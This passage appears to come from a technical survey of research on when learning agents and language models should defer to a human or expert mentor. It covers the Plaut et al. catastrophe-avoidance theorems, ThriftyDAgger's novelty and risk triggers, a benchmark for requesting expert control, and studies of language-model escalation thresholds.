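The expert's reliability can also change. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier work assumes this reliability is fixed, though people get tired. Their deferral model takes the expert's recent results as an input. In the new situation from the table, a mentor whose error rate rose from 5% to 49% would no longer be worth asking, because the loss would be 51 from asking and 50 from acting.

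### Why unfamiliarity can be a reason to ask

The table assumes that the policy's chance of error in the new situation is known to be 50%. In practice it has to be estimated, and an error predictor trained on familiar scenes may well output 1%.

Even a small chance that the estimate is badly wrong can justify asking. Suppose some unfamiliar inputs are like the brightened scene, the rest are like the new situation, and we can't tell in advance which are which. Given the costs in the table, asking about all of them is better on average than asking about none once more than one in 44 is like the new situation.

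The argument is stronger when a mistake is irreversible. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, even a policy with a 1% chance of error should ask a perfect mentor, and it should act alone only if its chance of error is at most 0.02%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, engineers would need about 15,000 error-free trials on similar inputs. They have few or no such trials for an unfamiliar input, which is itself a reason to ask.

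### A formal version

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) turn this argument into a theorem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, an agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action the mentor would take. The payoff of a round is the chance of getting through it without catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent's score is the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. With a payoff of 99.9% in each of 1,000 rounds, that chance is only 37%. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor.

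The main assumption is local generalization. If the mentor recommended an action for input x′, taking that action at another input x adds at most κ times the distance between x and x′ to the risk of taking the mentor's action for x. With κ = 0.1 and a distance of 0.2, reusing the old advice adds at most two percentage points of risk.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their construction divides the inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and advice about one section doesn't help in the next. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests for help. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections.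 With κ = 1, a wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.0025% per round, but the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe is below one in 50,000.

The positive result requires that the mentor's policy belong to a class simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where mistakes are never catastrophic. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and gives less weight to candidates that disagree with the answers. In each round, it draws a candidate and considers its action. It then finds the nearest earlier input for which it asked out of unfamiliarity and the mentor recommended that action. If that input is too far away, the agent asks the mentor instead of acting. Learning from the mentor limits how often the agent is wrong, and the distance check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. As the number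 of rounds grows, both the share of rounds with a request and the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe shrink to zero.

The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help can shrink very slowly. The bound on the number of requests grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of input dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is 100,000 requests in one dimension and about 720,000 in ten. The guarantee also requires a distance measure under which nearby inputs are similarly safe. A network that gives dogs and cats the same features would place a dangerous input beside a safe one, and the agent would not ask for help.

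A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), extends the result to agents whose actions affect the situations they face later and who can't start over. The agent must now also earn reward, so it can't always be cautious. Under similar assumptions, its average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help still go to zero over time.

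In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study what caution can achieve for an agent without a mentor. The agent can do nothing, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative far from familiar inputs. An agent that always tries the policy on the first input, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss. But if every input is far from the familiar ones, the agent cannot learn safely, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss compared with the best choices will approach zero.

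An agent can also respond to novelty through its own estimate of how well things will go. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives some probability to every conceivable environment, including very bad ones, and hands control to a mentor when the expected value of continuing falls too low. It needs no separate novelty score because an event that might lead to disaster directly lowers the expected value.

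### Asking when a state is novel or risky

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use both novelty and risk to decide when a robot that learns from a human's corrections should ask for help. The robot measures novelty by how much several copies of its policy, trained on different samples of the human's data, disagree about the next action. It measures risk with a learned estimate of its chance of reaching the goal from its current state. It asks for help when either novelty or risk is too high. The risk estimate affects this decision only in familiar states, since novel ones already trigger a request. Hoque and colleagues argue that the estimate should be trusted only near its training data.

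A novelty test alone would miss bottlenecks, which are familiar moments that leave little room for error, such as threading a ring over a cylinder. The supervisor sets a budget for help, for example 1% of time steps, and the method uses past states to set both thresholds to match it.

In simulation, the robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. It started from 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps with help.

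| When the human takes over | Human actions per successful training attempt | Successes without help | Successes with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (demonstrations only) | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| When the human chooses | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| When the state is risky | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| When the state is novel | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| When it is novel or risky | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

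The robot with both signals also received the most human actions, which may explain part of its lead. The last column fits the precautionary argument better. The robot with only the risk signal failed 8 of 20 attempts although a human was ready to help, and in its successful attempts it asked for help only a quarter as often as the robot with both signals. A risk estimate that is wrong in unfamiliar states would produce this pattern, though 20 attempts is a small sample.

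In a second experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 with the next best method, and the players found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 21. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around pegs, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, while the policy trained with a human choosing when to step in succeeded in 10 of 15.

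*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) replaces both signals with a general-purpose model's estimate of task progress, based on the video and the instruction. The robot asks for help when the estimate drops sharply or stalls. On four simulated tasks, the method detected failures with a balanced accuracy of at least 96% and matched or beat ThriftyDAgger's rule and several of the robot failure detectors described earlier. One setting, chosen in simulation, also worked on four real tasks. But progress drops only after something has gone wrong, so a drop can't warn of the error in advance.

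### A benchmark for requesting control

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for choosing, at every time step, whether a novice policy or an expert should act. The 19 environments were grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. In each, the novice had mastered the training tasks, and the expert was competent at changed test tasks, such as larger mazes or blocks of new colours. None of the methods had worked with the expert before the test.

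Each step under the expert's control reduced the reward by a fraction α of the average reward per step. At α = 1, a novice that always deferred would end up with about zero reward. Danesh and colleagues averaged the results over values of α from 0 to 1, because users differ in how much they mind being asked for help.

Novelty detection did poorly at deciding when to ask for help. The benchmark's novelty detector, Deep SVDD, trains a network to map familiar inputs into a small sphere and scores new inputs by their distance from the sphere's centre. Thresholds on the novice's confidence, such as its highest softmax probability, significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. This was a single detector with default settings, so a better one might narrow the gap.

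Confidence did not reliably show when to ask for help either. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, was among the strongest. Timing may be part of the reason. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the CoinRun agent could ask for help. Confidence thresholds mostly triggered requests after it had run past the coin, and random requests did as well as the novelty detector.

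To find out what limited the existing methods, Danesh and colleagues trained a coordination policy directly on the test tasks with the expert present, which no real system could do. This policy did substantially better than the existing methods in 10 of the 19 environments. Choosing the existing methods' thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions helped little in most environments. The main limit was therefore the form of the rule, a single threshold on a single score. In 15 environments, the specially trained policies also did better with raw observations than with only the novice's internal features or action probabilities, so the novice's signals often lack the information needed to decide when to ask.

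### Language models that escalate

A language-model agent can decide for itself when to pass a task to a person or a stronger model. Under the deferral rule, its threshold for doing so should depend on the costs and on how good the mentor is. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the thresholds implied by models' behaviour instead vary from model to model and can't be predicted from model size. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those of two Qwen3.5 models differed by 25.

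Stating the costs in the prompt and letting the model reason at length brought its choices close to optimal. Fine-tuning improved them further, and the improvement carried over to other subjects and costs. The tests used yes-or-no predictions with known, fixed costs.

On longer tasks, an agent must also decide when to give up. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes an agent that updates its estimated chance of success as it reasons, and hands over to a stronger model once the expected loss from continuing exceeds that from deferring. If the signals it receives are independent given whether it will succeed, the best policy is to defer when that estimate falls below a threshold, which changes as the task goes on.
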